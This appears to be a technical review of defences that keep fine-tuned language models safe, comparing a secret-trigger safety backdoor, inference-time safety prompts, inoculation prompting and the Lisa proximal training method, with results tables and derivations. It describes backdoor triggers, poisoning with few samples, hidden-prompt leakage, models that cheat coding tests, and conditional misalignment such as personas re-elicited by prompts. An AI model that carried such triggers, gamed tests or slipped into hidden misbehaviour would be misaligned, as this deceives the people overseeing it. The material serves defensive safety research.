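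These extra tokens resolve a conflict in the data. Suppose the customer's file holds 100 harmful requests with helpful answers, and the provider mixes in 11 similar requests with refusals. Without the tokens, the model sees the same kind of request answered in opposite ways, and the helpful answers outnumber the refusals nine to one. With them, the model can fit all 111 examples with a simple rule, refusing if the tokens are there and complying if they aren't. Wang and colleagues suggest that the customer's harmful examples may strengthen the defence, because they show the model what harmful requests look like without the tokens.

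This defence reverses the hidden-trigger attack by using the secret string to make a compromised model refuse. Backdoors appeal to attackers because they need little data, and Wang and colleagues give 1% of a training set as typical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) supports the idea that a few examples can be enough, describing the requirement as a roughly fixed number rather than a share of the data. In the same paper, fine-tuning a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo on at least 100 corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. A safety backdoor might fade similarly if the customer fine-tuned the model again, although the provider could add the marked examples to that run too.

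Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *BackdoorAlign*, the final version of their 2024 paper, that a model trained to refuse when it sees the string is unlikely to refuse everything, even though the string now comes before every request. Before fine-tuning, the model already refuses harmful questions and answers harmless ones. The marked examples only have to strengthen its refusal of harmful questions, and a handful of examples about harmful questions is too little to teach it to refuse harmless ones.

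### Results with 100 harmful examples

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning each on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 work plus the 11 safety examples. They trained all of Llama's weights. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs through OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service, which they could use because the method changes only the data and the system prompt. A provider's customers could not test the constrained objective this way, because it requires access to the loss.

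The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), measured by checking responses for refusal phrases, and the average harm grade from GPT-4. The last three columns show scores for general ability on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), MMLU and MT-Bench.

| Model and training | ASR | GPT-4 grade | ARC | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before fine-tuning | 3.27% | 1.11 | 51.19% | 45.81% | 7.16 |
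| Llama 2, no defence | 94.91% | 4.68 | 51.11% | 44.32% | 6.02 |
| Llama 2, unmarked safety examples | 34.91% | 2.49 | 50.68% | 45.30% | 6.32 |
| Llama 2, safety prefix | 3.64% | 1.22 | 51.88% | 45.21% | 6.25 |
| GPT-3.5, before fine-tuning | 5.45% | 1.25 | 82.49% | 67.87% | 8.56 |
| GPT-3.5, no defence | 75.64% | 4.86 | 69.77% | 66.18% | 8.38 |
| GPT-3.5, unmarked safety examples | 60.00% | 4.55 | 70.88% | 66.51% | 8.22 |
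| GPT-3.5, safety prefix | 14.91% | 1.73 | 69.17% | 66.37% | 8.46 |

With the prefix, Llama 2 had an ASR of 3.64% after fine-tuning, or 10 of 275 questions, almost the same as the 9 questions before fine-tuning. The protection was good but incomplete on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where attacks succeeded on 41 questions, up from 15 before fine-tuning.

The refusal-phrase count probably overstates how well the weaker defences work on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The unmarked examples lowered the average grade GPT-4 gave this model only from 4.86 to 4.55, while the prefix lowered it to 1.73.

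The prefix reduced the models' general ability by almost nothing beyond the loss already caused by the harmful fine-tuning. With or without the defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost about 13 points on ARC-Challenge and Llama 2 lost about one point on MT-Bench. These results support the argument that the models would still answer harmless questions normally. They are weaker evidence about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, because none of the three benchmarks was built to test for needless refusals.

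The method also worked against obedient-identity data. Wang and colleagues made 100 such examples from Alpaca. The prefix cut the ASR after training on them from 89.45% to 0.36% on Llama 2, and from 48.72% to 4.7% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. ARC accuracy was one to three points lower with the prefix.

All of these results date from 2024.

### Results with an ordinary task in the data

Wang and colleagues also tested the prefix on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the mixture of dialogue summaries and harmful examples described earlier, and with a similar mixture containing database queries. Task performance is the ROUGE-1 score, here on a scale of 0 to 1.

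| Training data and defence | Summaries, score | Summaries, ASR | Queries, score | Queries, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.26 | 3.27% | 0.16 | 3.27% |
| Task only | 0.48 | 6.55% | 0.95 | 8.73% |
| Task and harmful examples, no defence | 0.48 | 72.00% | 0.95 | 55.64% |
| The same, unmarked safety examples | 0.47 | 22.55% | 0.92 | 14.55% |
| The same, safety prefix | 0.46 | 10.55% | 0.91 | 6.91% |

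The prefix again gave the lowest ASR of any defence, but its lead over unmarked examples was smaller than with purely harmful data. It roughly halved the ASR on both tasks, whereas it had cut Llama's ASR to about a tenth on purely harmful data. The task scores fell by 0.02 and 0.04. The prefix accounted for 0.01 of each drop, and the unmarked safety examples accounted for the rest.

Wang and colleagues also ran the two tasks with no harmful examples, to see whether the prefix would prevent the smaller loss of safety that harmless data causes. ASR after training was 0.73% on both tasks, lower than the original model's 3.27%. But this test used 55 safety examples instead of 11, and the researchers did not try 55 safety examples without the prefix for comparison, so the prefix may account for only part of the improvement. Summary scores fell from 0.48 to 0.45 and query scores from 0.95 to 0.92.

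### What the prefix contributes

The string's apparent benefit could have two explanations other than a learned association. Odd text in front of a request might make a model more cautious, or the 11 safety examples might be enough without the string. Wang and colleagues tested both explanations on Llama-2-7B-Chat, after training it on the 100 harmful examples, by adding or removing the string at inference.

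| Safety examples in training | ASR without the string in use | ASR with the string in use |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 34.91% | 33.09% |
| Marked with the string | 26.18% | 3.64% |

Adding the string to a model that had never seen it changed the outcome for only 5 of the 275 questions, so the string has no useful effect of its own. But a model trained with the marked examples was seven times more likely to answer a harmful question when the string was missing, which is good evidence that it learned the association.

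On Llama 2, however, the marked examples also taught the model to refuse without the string. The ASR without it was 26.18%, compared with 94.91% for the undefended model. If the string had worked as a perfect backdoor switch, the two rates would have been about equal. The marked examples apparently taught general refusal somewhat better than the unmarked ones did. Most of the improvement on Llama 2 therefore came from having safety examples at all, and the string removed most of the remaining harm. The string probably accounted for more of the improvement on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where unmarked examples hardly helped, but Wang and colleagues report these controls only for Llama.

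They also tested string lengths of 10, 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens, with five random strings at each length. The average attack success rate fell as the strings got longer and levelled off at about 150 tokens. Longer strings would have added tokens to every request for no clear gain.

Random tokens worked better as the marker than text telling the model to behave safely. ASR was 3.64% with random tokens, 7.64% with Meta's default system prompt for Llama 2, and 7.27% with a 150-token instruction to be helpful and harmless, written by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that random tokens make a better trigger because they are so unlike anything else in the data. The gap is about ten questions, so it is suggestive at most, but the experiment does show that the marker's meaning is not what makes the model safe.

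The method worked with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The attack success rate on Llama 2 was 95.27% with no defence, 40.36% with unmarked safety examples and 2.91% with the prefix. ARC accuracy was 46.84% with the prefix and 48.21% with unmarked examples, both below the original model's 51.19%.

A provider could try to match the prefix's effect by using more safety examples without it. Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and found an ASR of 33.09% with 100 unmarked examples, 9.82% with 200 and 4.73% with 300. The provider would therefore have needed three times as many safety examples as the customer had harmful ones to come close to what 11 marked examples achieved. The marked examples added little training time, raising the average per epoch from 16.40 to 18.77 seconds on a single GPU.

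### Which questions the provider chooses

Each safety example matters when there are only 11. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the questions in these examples, again on Llama 2 with 100 harmful examples in the data.

| Source of the 11 safety questions | ASR | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| One from each category of the benchmark | 3.64% | 51.88% |
| Random choice from the same benchmark | 7.64% | 50.85% |
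| Written by a language model | 20.73% | 50.51% |

The best set comes from the same benchmark as the test questions, but no question appears in both. The paper gives the details only in its appendices. Wang and colleagues randomly picked five of the benchmark's 30 questions in each category and set these 55 aside for the defence. They drew both the category set and the random set from the 55 and tested only on the remaining 275.

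The similarity between the safety questions and the test questions is harder to dismiss, because they share authors, categories and presumably much of their style. Real attackers would ask questions from neither set, so the third row of the table is probably the better guide to how well the method would work against them.

Even the third row is not a fully independent test. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to remove its safety training, then had it write harmful questions in each of the same 11 categories, showing it one example question per category. ASR was 20.73%, nearly six times the rate with the best set. This may be because the copy wrote worse questions rather than because the questions came from a different source, but the paper doesn't measure question quality, so it can't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't test the same model-written questions without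 the prefix.

A provider can reasonably cover every category, since it knows its own usage policy. But choosing questions at random from the same pool, which may miss some categories, doubled the ASR, so 3.64% should not be taken as the general strength of the method. Writing more than 11 examples would take a provider little effort, and is probably better than searching for the best 11 examples.

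### Tests by other groups

Three other groups have used the prefix method as a baseline for their own defences. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA. They used Wang and colleagues' published safety examples and judged answers by checking for refusal phrases. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained their own aligned models from the base version of Llama 2, because Meta's safety training data is not public. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used LoRA on data that was 10% harmful and reported the harmful score.

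All three compared the prefix with unmarked safety examples from a public collection by Bianchi and colleagues. The table gives the share of harmful answers in each test, which can be compared within a row but not between groups.

| Test | No defence | Unmarked examples | Safety prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues: 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 | 95.8% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| 100 harmful examples, Llama 3 | 94.9% | 3.6% | 10.9% |
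| Summaries and 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 | 45.5% | 10.3% | 14.6% |
| Summaries and 100 harmful examples, Llama 3 | 20.6% | 8.5% | 10.9% |
| Alpaca, Llama 2 | 86.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Hsiung and colleagues: 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 | 64.0% | 44.3% | 27.3% |
| 100 harmless list questions, Llama 2 | 69.7% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Alpaca, Llama 2 | 32.3% | 21.7% | 3.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues: film reviews, Llama 2 | 48.0% | 9.2% | 7.2% |
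| News topics, Llama 2 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 16.4% |
| Mathematics, Llama 2 | 56.0% | 17.6% | 38.8% |
| Mathematics, Qwen-2-7B | 30.0% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics, Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 2.8% | 4.8% |

The prefix reduced harm in every row, often by a lot. But these tests did not reproduce its large advantage over unmarked examples, which did better in eight of the thirteen rows, including all five of Hsu and colleagues' tests.

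Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the safety examples. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the marked and unmarked sets contained the same 11 questions and refusals, so the comparison isolates the string's effect. The other groups compared Wang's marked examples with Bianchi's unmarked ones, and a better unmarked set can evidently beat a marked one. The obvious next experiment is to put the string in front of Bianchi's examples, which no group seems to have done.

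Hsu and colleagues' percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 330, so they apparently tested on the full benchmark, including the 11 questions that Wang and colleagues had set aside for training. If the model refused all 11, leaving them out would raise the Llama 2 figure only from 7.6% to 7.8%.

Results conflicted most on Alpaca. Hsu and colleagues added only about ten safety examples to some 50,000 ordinary ones, and neither defence made much difference. GPT-4 graded the answers slightly more harmful on average with the prefix (2.56) than without it (2.25). This is evidence against relying on a fixed number of marked examples regardless of the size of the customer's file. Hsiung and colleagues used far more safety examples, apparently around 3% of the data, and the prefix cut harmful answers from 32.3% to 3.7%. A provider would probably have to add safety examples in proportion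 to the size of the upload, at least when the file is large.

Hsiung and colleagues also found that a model with the prefix still gave harmful answers 53.7% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca questions that ask for lists, a format that had proved especially damaging to safety. They ran the same test on a version of the model with no safety training. It gave harmful answers 63.3% of the time before fine-tuning and, with the prefix, only 14.0% afterwards. Wang and colleagues' explanation of their method assumes a model that already refuses harmful questions, so it is strange that the defence worked better on one that mostly did not. Neither result should carry much weight alone.

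Zhang and colleagues found that the prefix lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, a loss that Wang and colleagues did not find. After training, Qwen-2-7B scored 66.4% with no defence, 63.0% with unmarked safety examples and 54.6% with the prefix. It had scored 49.0% before fine-tuning, so the prefix removed about two-thirds of the gain from training. Gemma-2-9B lost about five points with the prefix, and Llama 2 lost about three. The original paper tested summaries and database queries, which may be less affected because a model can do them without a chain of steps that strange text at the start of the prompt might disturb.

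Zhang and colleagues also raised the share of harmful examples in the mathematics data from 0% to 20% on Llama 2. Safety examples without the prefix protected better at low shares, with a harmful score of 13.2% against 32.8% with the prefix when 5% of the data was harmful. The prefix did better at higher shares, and at 20% the scores were 38.0% with it and 43.6% without. This fits the idea that the prefix helps most when harmful examples far outnumber the refusals, though a harmful score of 38.0% would still be a failure. The newest models in any of these tests date from 2024, and none of them writes out its reasoning before answering.

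## What the prefix method depends on

The safety prefix protects a fine-tuned model only when it is in the input, so the provider has to add it to every request. The provider also has to keep it secret from customers, who could otherwise train against it. The harmful behaviour stays in the model and can return if the prefix is missing or stops working.

### Control of every request

The provider of a hosted service can easily add the string because all requests pass through its servers. The protection fails once anyone else holds the weights, since they can run the model without the string. In Wang and colleagues' tests, leaving it out brought back some of the harmful answers. Anyone with the weights can undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it again, but with the prefix method they would not need to. The constrained objective is sturdier in this respect because its protection is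 in the weights.

The provider also has to add the string, because a real attacker would leave it out. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo tests, Wang and colleagues put it in the system prompt, which customers normally write.

### Secrecy

A customer who knew the secret prefix could upload data that teaches the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues therefore built the prefix from random tokens, which makes it infeasible to guess. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{676}$ strings of 150 tokens. Ten tokens would allow about $10^{45}$, enough to keep the prefix secret. The extra length helps the model associate the prefix with safe responses.

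A leak is more plausible, because every input to the model contains the string and users can sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden instructions. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) studies this threat in customised models. Wang and colleagues did not report testing for leaks. A leak would probably matter most for the next fine-tuning job, since knowing the string does not let a user remove it from requests to a finished model. A provider could limit the damage by generating a new string for each job.

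*Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) favours triggers that people can read and audit, such as a label in the system prompt that turns on a safety mode. It reports that such triggers work reliably and resist tampering on four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It treats Wang and colleagues' method as a special case of its framework, but that framework assumes the model behaves normally without the trigger, which is not true after harmful fine-tuning. A readable label would suit a developer training its own model better than a provider whose customers may be attackers.

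### Long conversations and later training

Wang and colleagues tested safety with single questions, soon after training. They did not report safety tests on long conversations, where the safety prefix is far from the latest request, or on models that a customer had fine-tuned a second time.

Research on harmful triggers is mixed on whether they survive later training. Li, Liu and colleagues report in their survey that simple retraining on safety data can remove a trigger planted by an attacker. One explanation is that after a short trigger, the model's internal activations still mostly reflect the harmful request, so the new training overwrites the triggered behaviour too. This is another reason to think a safety trigger could fade.

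Other triggers have survived further training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, cite models from 2024 that kept their triggered misbehaviour through more fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against attacks. They also trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misbehave on unrelated topics, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then almost never misbehaved in ordinary tests, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when the system prompt resembled the coding data. This effect was small, and none of this work tested a trigger for refusing.

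### The cost of 150 tokens

The 150-token safety prefix is added to every request, so a service with a million requests a day would process 150 million extra tokens. The prefix doubles the input for a 150-token question but adds only 1.5% to a 10,000-token document.

Providers can avoid most of the extra computing by storing the model's internal results for the string and reusing them. This common technique works here because the string is always the same and always comes first. The stored results take up memory, and the string still uses some of the model's limited input space, but these are probably the method's least serious drawbacks.

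Reusing stored results does not remove the mismatch between training and use. Every real request includes the string, but the customer's examples do not. This may partly explain why the prefix lowered accuracy on mathematics in other groups' tests.

### Adding a safety prompt only in use

A mismatch between the prompts used in fine-tuning and in deployment can also protect a model. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models without a safety prompt and added one when the models were in use. Their main prompt was Meta's standard instruction for Llama 2 to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. The method needs no safety examples and no secret prompt.

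They compared this with the other three combinations. Each cell in the table gives task accuracy, then the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of 400 harmful requests whose answers GPT-4 gave its top harm score. For the general instructions, accuracy is the score on ARC-Challenge.

| Safety prompt | Llama 2, mathematics | GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics | Llama 2, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
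| Never | 33.4%, 11.0% | 72.7%, 22.8% | 47.3%, 36.3% |
| In training and in use | 33.5%, 18.1% | 73.1%, 27.0% | 40.5%, 21.5% |
| In training only | 31.6%, 6.8% | 71.0%, 36.3% | 39.3%, 18.5% |
| In use only | 30.0%, 1.1% | 72.4%, 4.5% | 46.8%, 2.5% |

Using the safety prompt only after training gave the lowest ASR every time and reduced accuracy by at most about three and a half points. Some of the benefit comes from the prompt itself, which lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASR from 27.3% to 0.8% even before fine-tuning. But training with the prompt removed most of that benefit, and on mathematics it left Llama 2 less safe than never using a prompt. Switching to a different safety prompt after training did not fix the problem.

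Lyu, Zhao and colleagues suspected that a model is most likely to show harmful habits from fine-tuning when requests have the same format as the training data. They say they do not yet understand why the method works.

The safety prompt also helped with requests that the safety examples did not cover. The researchers wrote 100 harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After training on mathematics and 2,483 safety examples, Llama 2 had an ASR of 0.25% on direct harmful requests but 14% on the disguised ones. Adding the safety prompt at test time cut the ASR on disguised requests to 4%.

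These experiments cover only well-meaning customers with harmless data, so they are not evidence that the method would stop an attacker. A safety prompt relies on what the model learned before fine-tuning, which harmful data can destroy. Wang and colleagues instead use a random string, which means nothing to the model until it is trained on the marked examples.

### Inoculation prompting

Two groups proposed the opposite kind of training prompt in October 2025, in separate papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). They take training data that shows an unwanted behaviour, add an instruction asking for that behaviour, and leave the instruction out when the model is in use. The model then shows the behaviour less than if it had trained on the same data without the instruction.

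The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trained behaviour more probable. A model gives Spanish words a low probability after an English question, but a high one if the prompt tells it to answer in Spanish. More probable words produce smaller gradients, so training with the instruction pushes the model less towards always answering in Spanish.

Tan and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompt said to respond in Spanish, the model mostly learned only the capitals. Under a neutral prompt asking it to be concise, 75% of its answers were in capitalised English, compared with 2% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, 96% of the answers were in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The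 effect of the Spanish training prompt was weaker without the request to be concise, with 35% of answers in capitalised English.

A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. The team first taught the model to speak German when its prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it went on speaking Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made the model speak German as Bob, so the Alice prompt kept German from spreading only when it already led the model to expect German.

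Wichers and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly a model $M$ shows a behaviour in context $C$. Let $M_0$ be the model before fine-tuning, $C_s$ the context with the instruction, and $T^*$ the level of the behaviour in the training data. Fine-tuning with the instruction then changes the behaviour in ordinary use by

$$k\,\big(T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\big)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over when the instruction is absent. If the data shows the behaviour at 90 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the instruction alone brings the untrained model to 80, training has only 10 points left to add. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was usually close to 1. The formula also predicts a side effect, which the test confirmed. An instruction asking for playful answers stopped the model from learning playfulness but also from learning empathy, presumably because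 playful answers tend to be warm.

If the formula is right, the instructions that work best are those that most strongly bring out the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in four of five tests, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth test used Qwen-2-7B, which had no instruction training and could not follow the instructions before fine-tuning. All its training examples were coding answers that were cheats, working only for the one test case shown. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it still solved more problems correctly than before fine-tuning.

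### Leakage

Inoculation does not remove the behaviour either. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The model then rarely misbehaved under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" brought the misbehaviour back, and "You write secure code" did so to some degree. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when prompted to, and one of the two also complied more often with harmful requests in general.

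Dubiński and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 whose answers matched Hitler's biography, all in one unusual format. When asked its name in that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying cut this to almost zero in most of the models they trained. But when they put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back to some extent. A different inoculation prompt leaked only when the test prompt was very similar to it, so it is hard to predict how much a given prompt will leak.

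Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts are most likely to bring a behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state like the one the inoculation prompt produced. A prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether it will bring the behaviour back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to try to confine bad behaviour, but prompts without the token still raised the rate of misbehaviour after further fine-tuning.

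Leakage may be smaller in the way AI companies would use the method. Anthropic reported that inoculation cut broad misbehaviour by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, and it has started using the method to train Claude. That training uses the model's own answers and reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested each separately. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

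### Marking the good examples or the bad ones

Wang and colleagues add a prefix to the good training examples and keep adding it to requests after training, whereas inoculation adds an instruction to the bad examples and drops it after training. A model trained with a safety prefix is therefore unsafe when the prefix is missing, while an inoculated model is unsafe when a prompt resembles the instruction. Inoculation adds no tokens to requests and does not depend on the provider controlling them, so some of its protection could survive the release of the weights. But any user can type a prompt that resembles the instruction, perhaps by accident, whereas users of a hosted model cannot remove the prefix.

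With Wang and colleagues' method, the provider doesn't need to know what is in the customer's file, but it does need its own examples of harmful questions and refusals, which should cover the kinds of harm it wants to prevent. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues' method needs no extra data, but it assumes the customer's file is harmless.

Inoculation requires the provider to know the unwanted behaviour before training and describe it well, but not to know which examples show it. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure coding answers, each with a trigger in the request, with 6,000 secure ones. They largely disabled the trigger, without naming it, by applying one instruction to the whole file that described the model as evil only when a request contained an unusual token. Calling the model evil without that condition worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of ability after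 inoculating clean data, although one model became worse at following instructions.

Knowing more about the examples may still help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared inoculating every example with leaving neutral prompts on some. On average across six set-ups, the selective version leaked less and kept more of the wanted behaviour. To use it, a provider would presumably have to sort the customer's data, which is difficult when moderation tools miss much of the harmful text.

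Neither 2025 paper includes models trained on harmful requests paired with full answers, the kind of data Wang and colleagues' method is meant to withstand. Tan and colleagues did check how their insecure-code models handled harmful requests, and inoculation made no significant difference.

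## Alternating safety and user training with a limit on drift

Wang and colleagues mix a handful of marked safety examples into the customer's file. Huang and colleagues use far more safety data and keep it separate, so the model alternates between training on the provider's data and the customer's. Their first version only alternated, and it protected poorly when the safety turns were short, which they blamed on the weights moving too far in each turn. The second version, Lisa (short for lazy safety alignment), limits that movement with a penalty. Any protection Lisa gives is in the weights, so the provider doesn't need a secret string or have to alter requests to the finished model.

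### Two-state training

Let $f(w)$ be the cross-entropy loss on the provider's safety data for a model with weights $w$, and let $h(w)$ be the loss on the customer's file. The provider wants weights that do well on both:

$$\min_w \; f(w) + h(w)$$

Two-state training, which the Lisa paper calls bi-state optimization (BSO), has roughly the same aim as mixing safety examples into the customer's file, but it splits the run into cycles. In each cycle the provider takes $K_1$ steps on safety data (the safety state) and then, starting from the resulting weights, $K_2$ steps on the customer's data (the user state). The customer receives the weights from the end of the last user state.

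Huang and colleagues first trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safe examples from BeaverTails. The resulting aligned model had a harmful score of 33.9%. The customer's file held 5,000 examples, mostly film reviews to label by sentiment, plus some harmful examples from BeaverTails. They trained with LoRA for 20 epochs in batches of five, or 20,000 steps, which makes about twenty cycles of 1,000 steps. The safety state reused the 10,000 examples from the original safety training.

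With each cycle split equally, 500 steps to each state, two-state training lowered the harmful score at every harmful ratio.

| Harmful ratio | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 34.6% | 49.1% | 51.6% | 52.5% | 53.6% | 52.8% |
| Two-state training | 34.4% | 41.7% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 50.2% | 50.7% |

Accuracy on the reviews stayed above 95% throughout. The benefit was 7.4 points when 5% of the data was harmful and only 2.1 points at 40%, which is modest given that half of all steps used safety data.

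Few providers would want to spend that much on every job, so the team tried cheaper splits at a harmful ratio of 10%.

| Split (safety steps/user steps) | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| 1000/0 | 34.0% |
| 900/100 | 37.3% |
| 700/300 | 42.2% |
| 500/500 | 46.0% |
| 300/700 | 46.4% |
| 100/900 | 48.4% |
| 0/1000 | 51.6% |

The first row shows a model that never trains on the customer's data, and the last shows standard fine-tuning. At 100/900, the split a provider could most easily use, two-state training lowered harm by only 3.2 points.

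### Excess drift

To find out why short safety states fail, Huang and colleagues tracked the safety loss, the size of the gradient of $f + h$, and the drift, which is the distance between the weights at the end of one state and at the end of the next. With few safety steps, the safety loss rose steeply during training. The 900/100 split had the lowest safety loss, a gradient that fell almost to zero, and the smallest drift. They conjecture that short safety states fail because of what they call excess drift, in which a long user state moves the weights to a point where only the customer's loss is low, and a short safety state cannot bring them back.

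These measurements cannot show that drift is the cause, because changing the split also changes how much safety training the model gets. With plain gradient descent and small steps, a cycle of 100 safety steps and 900 user steps has almost the same effect as 1,000 steps on the weighted loss $0.1f + 0.9h$. The lower weight on safety could therefore explain the results without drift. Lisa offers a better test because it keeps the split fixed and limits the drift directly.

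### The proximal term

Lisa adds a proximal term to the loss in each state, which penalises the squared distance between the current weights and a reference checkpoint, here the weights at the last switching point. Researchers had already used such terms in federated learning, where many devices train copies of one shared model, to keep each copy from drifting too far from the shared model.

Write $w_t$ for the weights at the end of a user state and $\tilde{w}_{t+1}$ for the weights at the end of the safety state that follows. The safety state aims for the $\tilde{w}_{t+1}$ that minimises $F_t$, and the user state for the $w_{t+1}$ that minimises $H_t$:

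$$F_t(w) = \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w_t - w\|^2 + f(w)$$

$$H_t(w) = \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\tilde{w}_{t+1} - w\|^2 + h(w)$$

The number $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\rho = 0$ gives back two-state training. In practice the provider does not solve either problem exactly but takes a fixed number of steps towards the answer:

1. Start from the aligned model and save a copy of its weights.
2. Take $K_1$ steps on safety data, adding the penalty on distance from the saved copy.
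3. Replace the saved copy with the current weights.
4. Take $K_2$ steps on the customer's data, adding the penalty on distance from the new copy.
5. Replace the saved copy again, and return to step 2 until training ends.

The default settings are 100 safety steps, 900 user steps and $\rho = 1$.

In the user state, the gradient at each step is $\nabla h(w) + \rho(w - \tilde{w}_{t+1})$. The second term is zero at the switching point $\tilde{w}_{t+1}$ and grows as the weights move away, so it can pull them back. The constrained objective of Qi and colleagues has no such pull, but it concentrates on the opening tokens, whereas the proximal term applies equally to every trainable weight. The proximal term also measures distance in the weights, and a short move in a harmful direction may change the model's answers more than a long move in a harmless one.

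### An example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$. Its safety loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and its user loss is $\tfrac12 (w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. The sum of the two losses is lowest at ½. The aligned model starts at 0.

If the provider solves each state exactly and uses no penalty, the weight goes to 0 in every safety state and to 1 in every user state. The customer receives the model at 1, where standard fine-tuning would have left it, so the safety training has no effect on the final model.

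With the penalty, setting each derivative to zero gives

$$\tilde{w}_{t+1} = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\, w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = \frac{1 + \rho\,\tilde{w}_{t+1}}{1+\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$, the safety state halves the weight and the user state moves it halfway to 1. Starting from 0, the weight is 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656 after the first three user states. The weight settles into alternating between $\rho/(1+2\rho)$ after each safety state and $(1+\rho)/(1+2\rho)$ after each user state.

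| $\rho$ | After safety state | After user state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

The gap is $1/(1+2\rho)$, so a stronger penalty brings the two states closer together but never makes them meet.

A stronger penalty also slows convergence. Each cycle multiplies the remaining distance to the final value by $(\rho/(1+\rho))^2$, which is 0.25 at $\rho = 1$ and 0.81 at $\rho = 9$. After five cycles at $\rho = 9$, the user state is at 0.34, short of its final value of 0.53. A run of limited length therefore stops short of the compromise, closer to the model's safe starting point, so some of the safety comes from unfinished training.

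The same example shows why the penalty helps when the split is uneven. Suppose now that the states are not solved exactly, and that 100 steps without a penalty close a tenth of the distance to a loss's lowest point. Then 900 steps close 61% of it. With 100 safety steps, 900 user steps and no penalty, the weight ends up swinging between 0.85 and 0.94, close to the customer's end. A 500/500 split gives 0.37 and 0.63. With the 100/900 split and $\rho = 9$, the values are 0.59 and 0.63, so the customer receives about the same model as with equal steps. The penalty stops the user state after a tenth of the distance, however many steps it has. It reduces the safety state's movement by only about a third, because 100 steps are too few for the limit to restrict it much.

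### The convergence theorem

Huang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about where the weights end up after many cycles. It treats Lisa as a search for two sets of weights at once, which together minimise

$$D(\tilde{w}, w) = f(\tilde{w}) + h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\tilde{w} - w\|^2$$

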